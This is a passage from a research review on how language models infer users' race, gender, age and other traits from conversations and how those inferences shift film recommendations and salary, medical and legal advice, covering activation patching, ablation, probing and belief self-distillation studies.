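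They measured the change in the films in two ways. The first was the distance between the plot summaries in the cued and neutral answers, after converting the summaries into lists of numbers. The second was the share of films in the cued answer that GPT-4o associated with the group, minus the share in the neutral answer. One author relabelled 90 films without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with them on 93% for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age, so the age results are the least reliable.

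The recommended films changed significantly for seven of the nine groups on Llama, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, for six on Mistral and for four on Qwen3-8B. A group counted if either measure passed a 5% significance test with no correction for multiple tests, so chance could account for nearly one group per model. Cues for Black users and for children changed the films on all five models, while cues for white users changed them on none. Perhaps the default recommendations already resemble what white users would get, but the experiment didn't test this. Recommending children's films to a child is sensible, so a change isn't always evidence of a stereotype.

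### Finding the layers that carry the cue

To find where the cue acts, Yan and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the cued conversation and saved the last token's activation at one layer. They then ran the neutral conversation, replaced its activation at that layer with the saved one, and looked at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The layer's score was

1 − (distance from patched to cued) / (distance from neutral to cued)

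If the neutral and cued probabilities start 0.20 apart and the patch reduces the distance to 0.05, the layer scores 0.75.

Patching is closer to a mediation test than steering, because the inserted activation is one the model itself produced in response to a cue, at its natural size. But the patch transplants the whole activation, which can also carry the topic, the tone and anything else the model has computed by that point. A high score therefore shows that the cue's influence passes through the layer, but doesn't show that it takes the form of a demographic estimate. In the final layers a high score is nearly guaranteed, because the model calculates the next token almost entirely from the activations there.

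For the ten highest-scoring layers, the researchers then measured the difference between the cued and neutral activations:

s = ‖**a**(cued) − **a**(neutral)‖ / ‖**a**(request alone)‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The researchers checked whether a larger s went with a larger change in the recommended films across the 50 conversations in each group. The highest correlation was 0.87, for Asian cues on Llama. For Black cues, the correlations with the plot distance ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models, and for child cues from 0.39 to 0.71. For white cues, which hardly changed the films, the highest was 0.34. On Llama, the pattern also appeared for books and articles, but not for every group. The correlation between s and female-associated recommendations was 0.66 for films, 0.17 for books and −0.10 for articles.

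These correlations link the internal change to the answer more directly than a probe's accuracy can. But s measures how far the activation moved, not in which direction. Two prompts that leave the model in very different states should usually produce different answers, whether they differ in the user's race or in an unrelated detail such as a mention of submarines. The researchers had also used the same conversations to choose these layers for their effect on the output.

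### When two kinds of cue appear together

Real users have an age, a race and a gender at once, so Yan and colleagues also wrote conversations with two cues for one trait and two for another. They wanted to know whether the internal change **v**₁₂ was the sum of the changes that each pair of cues produced alone, and fitted

**v**₁₂ ≈ α**v**₁ + β**v**₂

If the two changes added exactly, both weights would be 1. On Llama, the average weights for race and gender were 0.84 and 0.80. Across all models and pairs of traits, the fit left between 30% and 42% of the combined vector's length unexplained, so the two changes combine partly by addition.

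In a control test, the researchers took **v**₁ and **v**₂ from a different conversation with the same kinds of cue, and the fit left about 90% of the length unexplained. If a cue for a Black user mainly activated one common "Black user" signal, vectors from another such conversation should have fit much better. Most of the internal change seems to be specific to the conversation, and may reflect details such as which food or festival the user mentioned.

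When a conversation contained both race and gender cues, the list of films changed by less than the sum of the two separate effects. On the three models tested, the shortfall averaged 28% to 38%. For example, if race cues alone changed the list by 0.30 and gender cues alone by 0.20, the two together would change it by about 0.31 to 0.36, not 0.50. A list of five films has limited room, and on Llama, race-associated films sometimes crowded out gender-associated ones. Conversations with Black and female cues raised the share of race-associated films by 21.6 percentage points but the share of gender-associated films by only 2.8.

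Some of the shortfall may come from the distance measure. Almost any change in wording can replace a film or two, so adding two separate distances counts this background variation twice. When Yan and colleagues counted the associated films and corrected for the neutral answers, the average departure from simple addition was less than a tenth of a percentage point for the first trait in each pair.

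### Deletion at strength 1, reversal at strength 5

The study's most direct evidence of use comes from ablation on Llama, Mistral and Qwen3-8B. For each trait, Yan and colleagues averaged the internal changes across conversations, removed the part that pointed along the other trait, and scaled the result to length one. They then edited the activations at a few layers:

**a′** = **a** − α(**a** · **v**)**v**

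Here α is the strength of the edit and is unrelated to the weights above. The edit multiplies the component along **v** by (1 − α). At strength 1, a component of 3 becomes 0, which is ablation as defined earlier. At strength 5, it becomes 3 − 15 = −12. This reverses the component and makes it four times as large, so the edit works more like steering in the opposite direction.

Most of the main results come from strengths of 4 or 5. The table compares them with the results of exact deletion and of prompting the model to ignore demographics. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of recommended films associated with the target trait. Each list has five films, so one film is 20 points.

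| Model | Target trait (other cue present) | Deletion, strength 1 | Best strength tested | "Ignore demographics" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Race (age) | −5.9 | −13.0 (strength 4) | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race (gender) | −1.9 | −9.2 (strength 5) | −4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender (race) | −0.9, not significant | −16.9 (strength 5) | +2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender (age) | −0.5, not significant | −3.9 (strength 5) | +5.3 |
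| Llama-3-8B | Race (gender) | −1.7, not significant | −3.0 (strength 2) | +2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gender (race) | +2.7 | +1.4 (strength 0.5) | −7.6 |

The largest reduction, for gender on Mistral, came from reversing the component, which removed almost one gender-associated film per list. Deleting the component (strength 1) removed only about one such film in every 22 lists. The large effect therefore shows that the direction can control the films, much as the Harvard test did, but gives little evidence of whether Mistral was relying on it.

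Deletion significantly reduced the target films in only three of the 18 combinations of model and traits. Two were the race results on Qwen3-8B, and the third was a 1.1-point fall in age-associated films on Mistral. Deletion significantly shifted plot distance in the expected direction in 11 of the 18.

The results for Qwen3-8B with race and age cues are the best evidence that an unedited model uses such a direction. In a repeat of that test, deleting the direction cut race-associated films by 6.0 points, while a random edit of the same size raised them by 0.9 points. At strength 5, matched random edits also changed the plots noticeably, and the edited lists shared only 39% to 59% of their content with the originals, compared with 76% to 89% at strength 1. Yan and colleagues therefore consider exact deletion the cleaner causal test.

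The weak results at strength 1 don't prove that the other models ignore demographic information. The averaged direction contains only what the conversations have in common, and the control test suggests this is a small part of each internal change. The researchers also didn't check whether a probe could still recover the trait afterwards from information elsewhere in the model.

The edits sometimes affected more than one trait. On Qwen3-8B, the edit that cut race-associated films by 13.0 points also cut age-associated films by 10.4. But on Mistral, reversing the gender component left race-associated films almost unchanged. The edits mostly preserved general ability, with accuracy on a standard exam-style test falling by at most 2.8 points at strength 5.

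### Ablation compared with a prompt

An alternative that doesn't require access to the activations is to prompt the model to ignore demographics. Yan and colleagues found that ablation at its best strength matched or beat the prompt on plot distance in 16 of 18 combinations. The largest ratio, 9.2 on Qwen3-8B, compares a shift of 0.055 with one of 0.006, so it is large mainly because the prompt had almost no effect in that case.

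The comparison changes when the measure is the share of associated films. On Llama, the prompt cut the share of gender- and age-associated films by 5.4 to 7.6 points, while ablation didn't reduce it at any strength. On Mistral, the prompt raised the share for gender. On Qwen3-8B, strong ablation beat the prompt for race, but exact deletion was only slightly better than the prompt with age cues and less than half as effective with gender cues. The researchers also picked the best of several ablation strengths, while the prompt had no setting to tune.

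Some of the prompt's effect on Qwen3-8B may be unrelated to the prompt's content. Adding the prompt raised the model's accuracy on the exam-style test from 63.4% to 73.4%, with gains in elementary mathematics as well. Yan and colleagues suspect that adding any system prompt changes the input's format in a way that affects this model's answers.

### An inferred identity or the topic of the cue

None of these edits shows whether the signal is an estimate of the user's identity. Yan and colleagues attribute the change in films to the cue, but they concede that the signal may be the cue's topic rather than its demographic meaning. They also do not claim that the model first infers who the user is. Both explanations for the Kwanzaa example therefore remain possible.

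In an additional test, they built directions from conversations in which the user stated the trait outright, then removed those directions from conversations that contained only cues. The conversations used to build the directions did not include cues such as festivals or playground games. If removing the directions still weakens the effect of the cues, the model must represent cues and statements in partly the same way.

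In all nine combinations of model and trait pair, the edit moved the films significantly away from the cued recommendations. But in eight of the nine it moved them less than the cue-based direction did, and for race on Mistral with age cues present, it did little more than a random edit. These results come from each direction's best strength, usually at or near 5, and rely on the plot distance, which large random edits also change. Even a stated identity doesn't fully separate the user from the topic, because a user who writes that she is Black has also made being Black a topic.

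## Whether demographics or topic drive answers in real conversations

Researchers wrote the Kwanzaa and miso soup conversations to signal a particular group. Real users write to get help, and they reveal things about themselves incidentally. To test the claim on real users, researchers need text by people whose demographics they know. They can then check how often a model identifies those demographics, whether its advice differs between groups, and whether the topics people bring up explain any difference.

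### Guessing who wrote a text

In the best-known study, *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked about eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, 97.8% for sex and 62.5% for income. In one example, GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn".

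How Staab and colleagues chose their data helps explain these scores. They took comments only from forums likely to reveal personal attributes. They then read the profiles, recorded whatever they could infer, and kept the labels they were at least "quite certain" of. Eight attributes for 520 people makes 4,160 possible labels, and they used 1,066, about a quarter. The 85.5% is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers when those readers were at least quite certain, not how often it would be right about an arbitrary Reddit user. A 2026 demonstration in The Straits Times has a similar weakness. The journalists invented a man called Marcus and wrote his questions, and three chatbots then correctly guessed many of his attributes.

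*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post, tested GPT-3.5 on about 300 words of each user's dating-site essays and checked its guesses against the users' own answers about themselves. The researchers first dropped profiles containing words that gave away the user's gender. They compared GPT-3.5's accuracy with a *majority baseline*, the score from always giving the most common answer. GPT-3.5 was right about gender for 86% of users, against a baseline of 50.4%, and about college education for 79%, against 55.6%. On sexuality it scored 67%, below the baseline of 93%, because it misclassified many of the straight users, who made up most of the sample.

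Both studies used models that are several generations old, and neither used chatbot conversations. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), a newer study, found that accuracy varied markedly between models and attributes. Its models also had access to profile pictures and followed accounts, so its results don't show how much can be inferred from text alone.

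*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used data much closer to ordinary use, the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, with roughly a thousand messages each. Llama 3.3 70B removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then guessed each user's gender, age bracket and country from the rest.

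They scored the guesses by F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of users labelled female who are women, and *recall* is the share of women labelled female:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For women, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.50, which gives an F1 of about 0.6. The average F1, weighted by group size, was 0.86 for country (against a majority baseline of 0.26), 0.76 for gender (baseline 0.52) and 0.51 for age (baseline 0.23).

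Those gaps look smaller when measured by plain accuracy. The group contained 697 men and 360 women, so always guessing "male" would be right 66% of the time. The model was right about 76% of the time, based on its recall for each gender. For age, always guessing the most common group would be right about 40% of the time, and the model was right about 52% of the time. The model misclassified many of the women as men and didn't correctly classify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Country was easier to infer, partly because Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. Place names may also have helped, since the methods section describes detecting them for a separate count of disclosures, not to decide which messages to delete.

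Zaman and Garimella also report that the model typically needed just the first 5% of a history to reach a stable, correct answer on gender. Some of that speed may come from answering "male" by default, which would identify every man at once. On average, the model needed 21% of the history for men and 37% for women.

### One conversation at a time

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek and colleagues asked what a model can infer from a single conversation. They used two public collections in which users had reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. In 3,113 of them, users could talk about anything. In the rest, the organisers asked them to discuss something controversial or related to their values. The other, the Community Alignment Dataset, supplied 26,521 English conversations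 by 1,220 people in India and the United States. About three-quarters of these began with one of 560 ready-made opening messages, such as a request for popular cafés in Pondicherry. Both collections drew their participants from data-labelling platforms, so the conversations may not resemble those the same people would have with a chatbot at home.

The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to read a PRISM conversation and pick one option for each of seven attributes. It answered for 7,481 conversations and refused the rest, which were mostly on controversial subjects. The scores below are percentages and equal plain accuracy because every user gets one label per attribute.

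| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Majority baseline | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |

When guessing users' demographics from conversations, Kimi beat the majority baseline, which always names the largest group, only on gender and English proficiency. Its accuracy on gender was about nine percentage points above the baseline, while its accuracy on age was two points below what always answering "18–34" would have achieved.

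A model can score below that baseline and still have learned something from the text. Suppose 73 of 100 users are white. A model that recognises 15 of the other 27 but misclassifies 20 of the white users scores 68%, below the baseline's 73%. The baseline also relies on information Kimi didn't have, which is which group is the largest. But Kimi's errors don't look like those in this example. Kimi chose "male", "white" and "18–34" too often and never chose "55+". The researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save computing, so it might do better with reasoning on.

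A model may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers, so Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They scored the probes by macro F1, which gives each group equal weight regardless of size. The best probes reached about 0.40 with all groups included. With only two groups of equal size, often from opposite ends of a scale, such as users aged 18–24 and users over 55, they reached about 0.70, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. For every attribute except education in PRISM, the probes beat both baselines in some of the later layers.

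Probes can therefore read user attributes from a model's activations in real conversations, but much less accurately than the Harvard probes, which reached 94% to 98% on scripted chats. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to read, which makes sense because it shows directly in the user's wording. The researchers lacked the computing power to probe models larger than 12 billion parameters, so the signal could be stronger in larger models.

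### How much the advice differs

To measure the effect on advice, the researchers added a question to the end of each conversation. They drew 50 questions in each of five areas (salary, medical, legal, political and government benefits) from a set that Kearney, Binns and Gal published in 2025. In one salary question, the user has an offer for a public relations job in Washington and asks what starting salary to request. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered with a single number or with yes or no. For each conversation, the researchers averaged the 50 answers in each area, which gave an average salary for the salary questions and a percentage for each of the other four areas.

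Group averages differed significantly in 136 of 240 combinations of model, collection, attribute and area, where chance alone would produce two or three. The figure of 136 may be too high, because the test treats conversations as independent, but each participant in the Community Alignment Dataset contributed about 22.

The differences between demographic groups were small. Where salary advice differed significantly, the two most distant groups were $342 apart on average and $883 at most. Two individual conversations could produce salaries up to $20,000 apart. In the other areas, the average gap between the most distant groups ranged from 0.7 percentage points for legal questions to 2.2 for benefits, and the largest gap was 4.9 points. At most, two questions in 50 got a different answer.

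The last comparison exaggerates the contrast, since averages over many people always vary less than the most extreme pair of individuals. The questions may also have kept the group differences small, because they are unrelated to the conversations they follow and each salary question already includes the job, employer, city, education and experience. When a user leaves those details out, the model has more to infer.

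### What predicts the advice

Neplenbroek and colleagues then looked for the features of a conversation that best predict the advice. They fitted a regression for each combination of model, collection and area, 30 in all. Each one predicts the average answer as a weighted sum:

predicted answer = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The features x include the topic, the user's reported demographics, and measures of emotion, politeness, reading ease, length and word choice. As in probe training, the researchers penalised large weights, here with a method called elastic net. It minimises

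Σ (actual − predicted)² + λ₁ Σ |b| + λ₂ Σ b²

The λ₁ term pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero, and the λ₂ term spreads weight across features that overlap.

The regression accounted for 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary advice on the Community Alignment Dataset. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries, and those about budget travel or job hunting led to lower ones, much as in the earlier Lisbon example. Other effects are harder to explain. Talking about pets made users more likely to be told to see a doctor. Talking about abortion led to more favourable legal advice from Gemma and less favourable advice from Qwen.

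This table gives the average size of the weights in the salary regressions, in dollars.

| Collection | Model | Topic | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Gemma | 841 | 42 |
| Community Alignment | Llama | 700 | 31 |
| Community Alignment | Qwen | 589 | 26 |
| PRISM | Gemma | 251 | 55 |
| PRISM | Llama | 329 | 52 |
| PRISM | Qwen | 18 | 13 |

In the Community Alignment Dataset, topic outweighs demographics by more than twenty to one as a predictor of the recommended salary. The organisers randomly assigned the ready-made openings, so users' demographics can't explain why those topics go with different recommendations. This is good evidence that the conversation itself changes the advice.

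In PRISM, where people mostly wrote their own openings, topic's lead over demographics shrinks to about five or six to one for Gemma and Llama and nearly disappears for Qwen. The measure of topic is cruder there, with only 22 broad clusters, and 30% of conversations belong to none of them.

The weights may not all be on the same scale. The researchers report rescaling all features so that a weight gives the effect of one standard deviation. But no opening appears in more than 233 of the 26,521 conversations, so on that scale Llama's largest topic weight, $4,218, would mean that one opening changes the salary by over $45,000. That is more than twice the largest difference between any two conversations. The topic weights are more likely plain differences between conversations with and without the topic. If so, they aren't comparable with the weights for features such as politeness, and are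 comparable with the demographic weights only if the researchers handled both the same way.

### Same topic or same group

A simpler comparison avoids this problem. The researchers took pairs of PRISM users and sorted them by whether the two belonged to the same group and whether they discussed the same topic. For Gemma, the average difference between the two users' recommended salaries was:

| | Same group | Different group |
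|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194, compared with $4 to $25 for changing the group. Topic also mattered more for the other two models and in every other area.

Two users from the same group discussing the same topic still get salary answers $1,483 apart, so neither group nor topic accounts for most of the variation. The rest may come from the exact wording, the chatbot's earlier replies, or differences within a topic cluster as broad as "travel".

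Comparing pairs also tends to understate gaps between averages. If salaries within each group follow a bell curve, a $342 gap between two groups' averages would raise the typical difference between individuals from $1,483 to only about $1,508. By the same rough calculation, an increase to $1,677 corresponds to a gap of about $960 between topics. Topic would then matter about three times as much as group, although the raw increase is about eight times as large for topic ($194) as for group ($25).

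### Topics that stand in for groups

The gap in average advice that topic proxies produce is a sum over topics:

gap between groups = Σ (share of topic in group A − share in group B) × effect of the topic

Suppose that talking about a job search lowers the salary a model later recommends by $1,000, and that job searches make up 12% of younger users' conversations but 4% of older users'. Job search is then a topic proxy for age, and it makes the average recommendation $80 lower for younger users than for older users.

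In PRISM's real conversations, younger, non-white and unmarried users discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why younger users get slightly lower salary recommendations. People in Europe and the Americas talk more about pets, and the models more often advise them to see a doctor about the same symptoms.

To estimate how much of the demographic effect is explained by topic, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared the regressions with and without topic. Adding topic reduced the weight of the demographic features by a median of 15%, averaged over the 30 regressions. Individual results ranged from a 42% reduction to a 12% increase.

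The 15% is a rough guide at best. It averages a reduction of about 9% for PRISM and 21% for the Community Alignment Dataset. One would expect the larger reduction in PRISM, because people can only reveal themselves through topics they choose. Adding hundreds of topic features to a penalised regression may by itself shrink the other weights. But the drop may also understate topic's role, because the word-choice measures were in the regressions throughout and already capture part of the topic. Most of the demographic association remained after the researchers accounted for topic. The remainder could come from finer differences in topic, from writing style, or from an inference about the user.

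A topic effect doesn't rule out inference either. A model could infer from job hunting that a user is young and lower the salary for that reason. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model's explanations for its guesses often cited technical topics as evidence that a user was male. The regressions can't reliably detect this kind of inference because they use the demographics that users reported, which may differ from what the model inferred.

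The researchers also told Llama and Qwen to consider possible bias from user characteristics and keep their advice fair. This cut the number of significant group differences in political answers from 16 to 9, but the average salary gap between the most distant groups barely changed, going from $334 to $336. If that gap comes from talk of budgets and job searches, an instruction about user characteristics might do little to reduce it.

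### Kinds of cue and the default to "White"

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of signalling a user's race or gender in 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. The four cues were a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and a plain statement of identity. The earlier conversations came from American participants in PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset. The researchers also asked each model whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

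| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | Near 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Without any cue, Llama and OLMo answered "White" for nearly every prompt, while GPT-5.2 answered "Unknown". Llama would therefore score almost perfectly on a test containing only white users. Because a model's answer can reflect a habit of guessing rather than knowledge about the user, *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives models questions with no demographic information and checks whether they decline to answer.

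Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether the advice followed the race they had signalled or the race the model had inferred. Inferred race significantly predicted the advice in seven of nine combinations of model and task, and in those seven it had a larger effect than signalled race. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by $1,239 according to inferred race and by a statistically insignificant $238 according to signalled race. This fits the idea that models act on their own estimate of the user. But the models seldom inferred "Black" unless the prompt stated it, so the result may mainly reflect how they respond to stated identities.

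OLMo's results point the other way. It never inferred that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet the dialect changed its outcomes by 4% to 8%, more than for either other model. OLMo may have been responding to the grammar alone. It may instead have formed an estimate of race that affected its advice but not its answer to a direct question, and only a test of its activations could rule that out. Reading level, a simple measure of sentence and word length, predicted the advice in all nine combinations.

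The kind of cue mattered more than the group it signalled. Changes in the advice correlated at 0.98 between Black and white users when the kind of cue was the same, but at only 0.66 within the same group when the kind of cue differed. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race got the better outcome. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compares names and stated identities with conversation histories written by people and by language models, and also finds that the choice of cue changes the conclusions. A test that uses only names therefore can't predict what happens in a conversation where the user never gives a name.

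### Why the studies disagree

The results for gender show how far apart the studies are.

| Text the model read | Source of the gender label | Majority baseline | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments from revealing forums | Researchers' reading of the profile | Not reported | 97.8% |
| About 300 words of dating essays | The author | 50.4% | 86% |
| A full ChatGPT history, with self-descriptions removed | Platform records | 66% | about 76% |
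| One PRISM conversation | The user | 49.8% | 58.6% |

The last three rows can be compared by the share of the baseline's errors that each model avoided. That share was 72% for GPT-3.5 on the dating essays, about 29% for Llama 3.3 70B on the ChatGPT histories, and 18% for Kimi on the single conversations.

The amount of text may explain part of the difference between a full history and one conversation, but it can't explain why models guessed better from 300 words of a dating essay than from months of chatbot use. People write dating essays to describe themselves, while requests to fix code or draft an email are usually about something else. But when *Language Models Model Us* switched to student essays on set topics, GPT-3.5 still identified the gender of 80% of the writers, so self-description isn't the whole explanation. The studies also used different models and populations. The ChatGPT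 donors were unusually comfortable with technology, which would make the women among them easy to mistake for men.

How accurately a model infers demographics depends partly on how much users disclose about themselves. Before filtering, 34.5% of the messages in the ChatGPT histories contained personal information, mostly about work, education, habits and moods. Zaman and Garimella removed explicit self-descriptions because they were testing whether anonymised logs are safe to share. A chatbot in ordinary use receives those self-descriptions, so it has more information than their model did. PRISM conversations are a hard test because they rarely mention the user's demographics.

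Scripted conversations make the task easier than either, because they usually pack more cues into a few turns than a real user would.

The studies of real users have not tested whether a long chat history changes a model's advice. Zaman and Garimella measured what a model can infer from such a history, while Neplenbroek and colleagues measured advice after a single conversation. Many chatbots now remember past chats, and it remains untested in these studies whether gaps in advice between groups grow as that memory fills up.

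## What the model believes about a user, right or wrong

The tests on real conversations mostly compared a model's guesses with what users had reported about themselves. By that standard the guesses on PRISM were weak, but a model's wrong guess about a user can still affect its replies. If it takes a woman for a man, it may suggest a dinner jacket when she asks what to wear to a wedding. The *model's belief* about her gender explains that reply, not her true gender. "Belief" here means the set of probabilities the model assigns, such as 80% male and 20% female, and doesn't imply that the model has thoughts as people do.

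Suppose 50 men and 50 women use a chatbot, and the model assumes that users who ask about programming are men and the rest are women. If 40 of the men and 35 of the women ask about programming, the model is right about 55 users, the 40 men who asked and the 15 women who didn't. If that belief is the only trace of gender in the activations, a probe trained on users' true gender will also be right for 55% of users. A researcher might conclude that the model has hardly any belief about users' gender, even though a probe trained on the model's belief could reach 100% accuracy and 35 women may be getting answers meant for men.

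Researchers can't directly look up what a model believes about a user, so they have to decide what counts as a belief. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, instead look at how the model handles requests whose answers depend on the user attribute being studied, such as where to renew a driving licence.

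### Belief self-distillation

*Distillation* means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. In *belief self-distillation*, both are copies of the same model. The first copy reads a conversation, and the second has to give the same answers about the user without seeing that conversation. Training changes only a small connection between the two copies.

Holmov and colleagues first record the model's beliefs by following a conversation with a multiple-choice question about one attribute of the user and noting the probability the model gives to each answer letter. Because the order of the options can sway a model, they repeat the question in different wordings and with the options reordered, then average the results. For education, this might give a belief **b** of 80% "university" and 20% "school".

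They then take the activation **h** at the last token of the conversation, with no question about the user added, and compress it from 4,096 numbers to 128:

**v** = A**h**

The second copy receives only the question. A second set of weights, B, expands **v** to full length and adds it to that copy's own activation:

new activation = old activation + B**v**

The second copy now gives its own probabilities, **b̂**. Training adjusts A and B to make these match the first copy's:

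loss = average of Σ b(x) × ln(b(x) / b̂(x))

The sum is over the possible answers x, and the average is over conversations and attributes. The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the first copy gives 80% and 20% while the second, with no information about the user, gives 50% and 50%, the divergence is 0.19. If adding **v** moves the second copy to 75% and 25%, the divergence falls to 0.007. The second copy is never given the conversation, so any information it has about the user must come through the 128 numbers.

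After training, researchers can read **v** with linear probes that predict the first copy's top answer. They can also edit **v**. To change "male" to "female", they take the average **v** for users the model classifies as women, subtract the average for users it classifies as men, and add the difference to the model's activations through B.

### How well the vector can be read and edited

Holmov and colleagues used about 27,000 real chatbot conversations from a public collection called WildChat and about 31,000 adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model misbehave. The 13 attributes were five socio-demographic ones (gender, continent, education, political orientation and income) and eight others, such as mood and trust in AI.

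Compressing the activation to 128 numbers lost little information about the model's beliefs. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes predicted those beliefs with a macro F1 of 0.67 from the 128 numbers, compared with 0.70 from the full activation and 0.32 from random vectors. These scores don't measure whether the beliefs were true.

To test editing, the researchers took 86 pairs of values, such as male to female, and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answers flipped. They compared the trained vector with ordinary steering of the full activation and with a random vector.

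| Model | Trained vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The five socio-demographic attributes flipped in 79% of cases on Llama, 59% on Qwen and 50% on OLMo. Continent flipped in only 18% of cases on Qwen.

The comparison favours the trained vector because B, unlike ordinary steering, was trained to change the answers to these same multiple-choice questions. The trained B did better than a random set of weights on 85 of the 86 pairs on Llama, 71 on OLMo and 62 on Qwen, so where the edit enters the activations matters a great deal. The researchers also tried a range of strengths, on Llama up to nearly twice the average length of an activation, and reported the best one. As in the earlier steering tests, the edit may therefore be larger than any natural shift.

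The edit was also imprecise. On Llama, changing one attribute also flipped the answers about the other 12 in 37% of cases on average. Ordinary steering flipped its target attribute less often than that. Someone who used this method to make a model treat a user as poor might also change the model's answers about her education or mood.

Holmov and colleagues count flips only on multiple-choice questions, so their counts don't measure how often the edit changes a model's advice. They do give examples in which the edit changed the main character of a story or a film recommendation. They also report that a model's belief about a user's intent, which is not a demographic attribute, can affect whether it refuses a request.

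The average **v** across all conversations suggests what kind of user these models assume by default. Probes classify it as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, but with low confidence. The three models represent individual users' differences from that average in similar ways. In conversations where two models' beliefs disagreed, the researchers translated the first model's vector into the second's representation. The second model's probe returned the first model's belief 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random translation. Several chatbots might therefore make the same mistake about the same person. But all three models' vectors came from the same texts and questions, so some of the similarity could come from the texts rather than a shared picture of users.

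### From stated attributes to natural conversations

Many of the probes described earlier were trained on conversations in which users stated their attributes, or on scripts full of cues. Holmov and colleagues tested whether such probes still work when the model must infer these attributes from a natural conversation.

They placed a statement such as "I don't have much money" before an ordinary task, such as explaining why people must file tax returns. Combining 100 tasks with several phrasings for every attribute value produced 15,000 messages. They trained one set of probes on these messages and another on the beliefs the model had reported after the collected conversations, then tested both sets on both kinds of text. The table gives macro F1 averaged over the 13 attributes, for which chance is about 0.34.

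| Model | Trained on statements, tested on statements | Trained on statements, tested on conversations | Trained on conversations, tested on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A probe that is almost perfect on statements such as "I don't have much money" is only slightly better than chance at predicting the income a model will assign to a user after a real chat. Probes trained on conversations kept more of their accuracy when tested on statements, scoring 0.58 to 0.72.

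Part of the fall may come from badly placed cut-offs. AUC, which doesn't depend on cut-offs, fell from about 1.00 to 0.66. That is still above the 0.50 expected by chance, so some of what the probes learned carries over. The two kinds of text also differ in length and format, and the statements always came at the start of a message. The "conversations" came from a collection in which more than half the texts were adversarial prompts, and eight of the 13 attributes weren't demographic.

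Bouchaud and Ramaciotti got much better results with names than with statements, with AUCs above 0.98. A first name is a short, strong cue in a message built around it, while a request to fix a spreadsheet may contain nothing comparable. Together, the two findings suggest that near-perfect accuracy on stated attributes is weak evidence about the beliefs a model forms in everyday use.

### Transluce's decoder

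A linear probe can detect only the attribute it was trained to detect. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model, called a decoder, to take another model's activations as input and answer open-ended questions about them. Choi and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, adapted this decoder to study what a model believes about its user.

The researchers paired system prompts, which are instructions placed before the chat, with user messages. Each system prompt described the user, for example as a mother of two, and the user's message asked something that depended on the description. The researchers kept a pair only if the model's reply reflected the described attribute, which left about 79,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about the attribute, giving it only the activations from the user's message so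 that it couldn't read the description.

They tested the decoder against what they call the model's *revealed belief*. To measure this belief about gender, they added a request to PRISM conversations for a made-up Wikipedia information box about the user and, separately, a request for a made-up obituary. GPT-4.1-mini judged which gender each reply assumed. They used a conversation only if both replies assumed the same gender.

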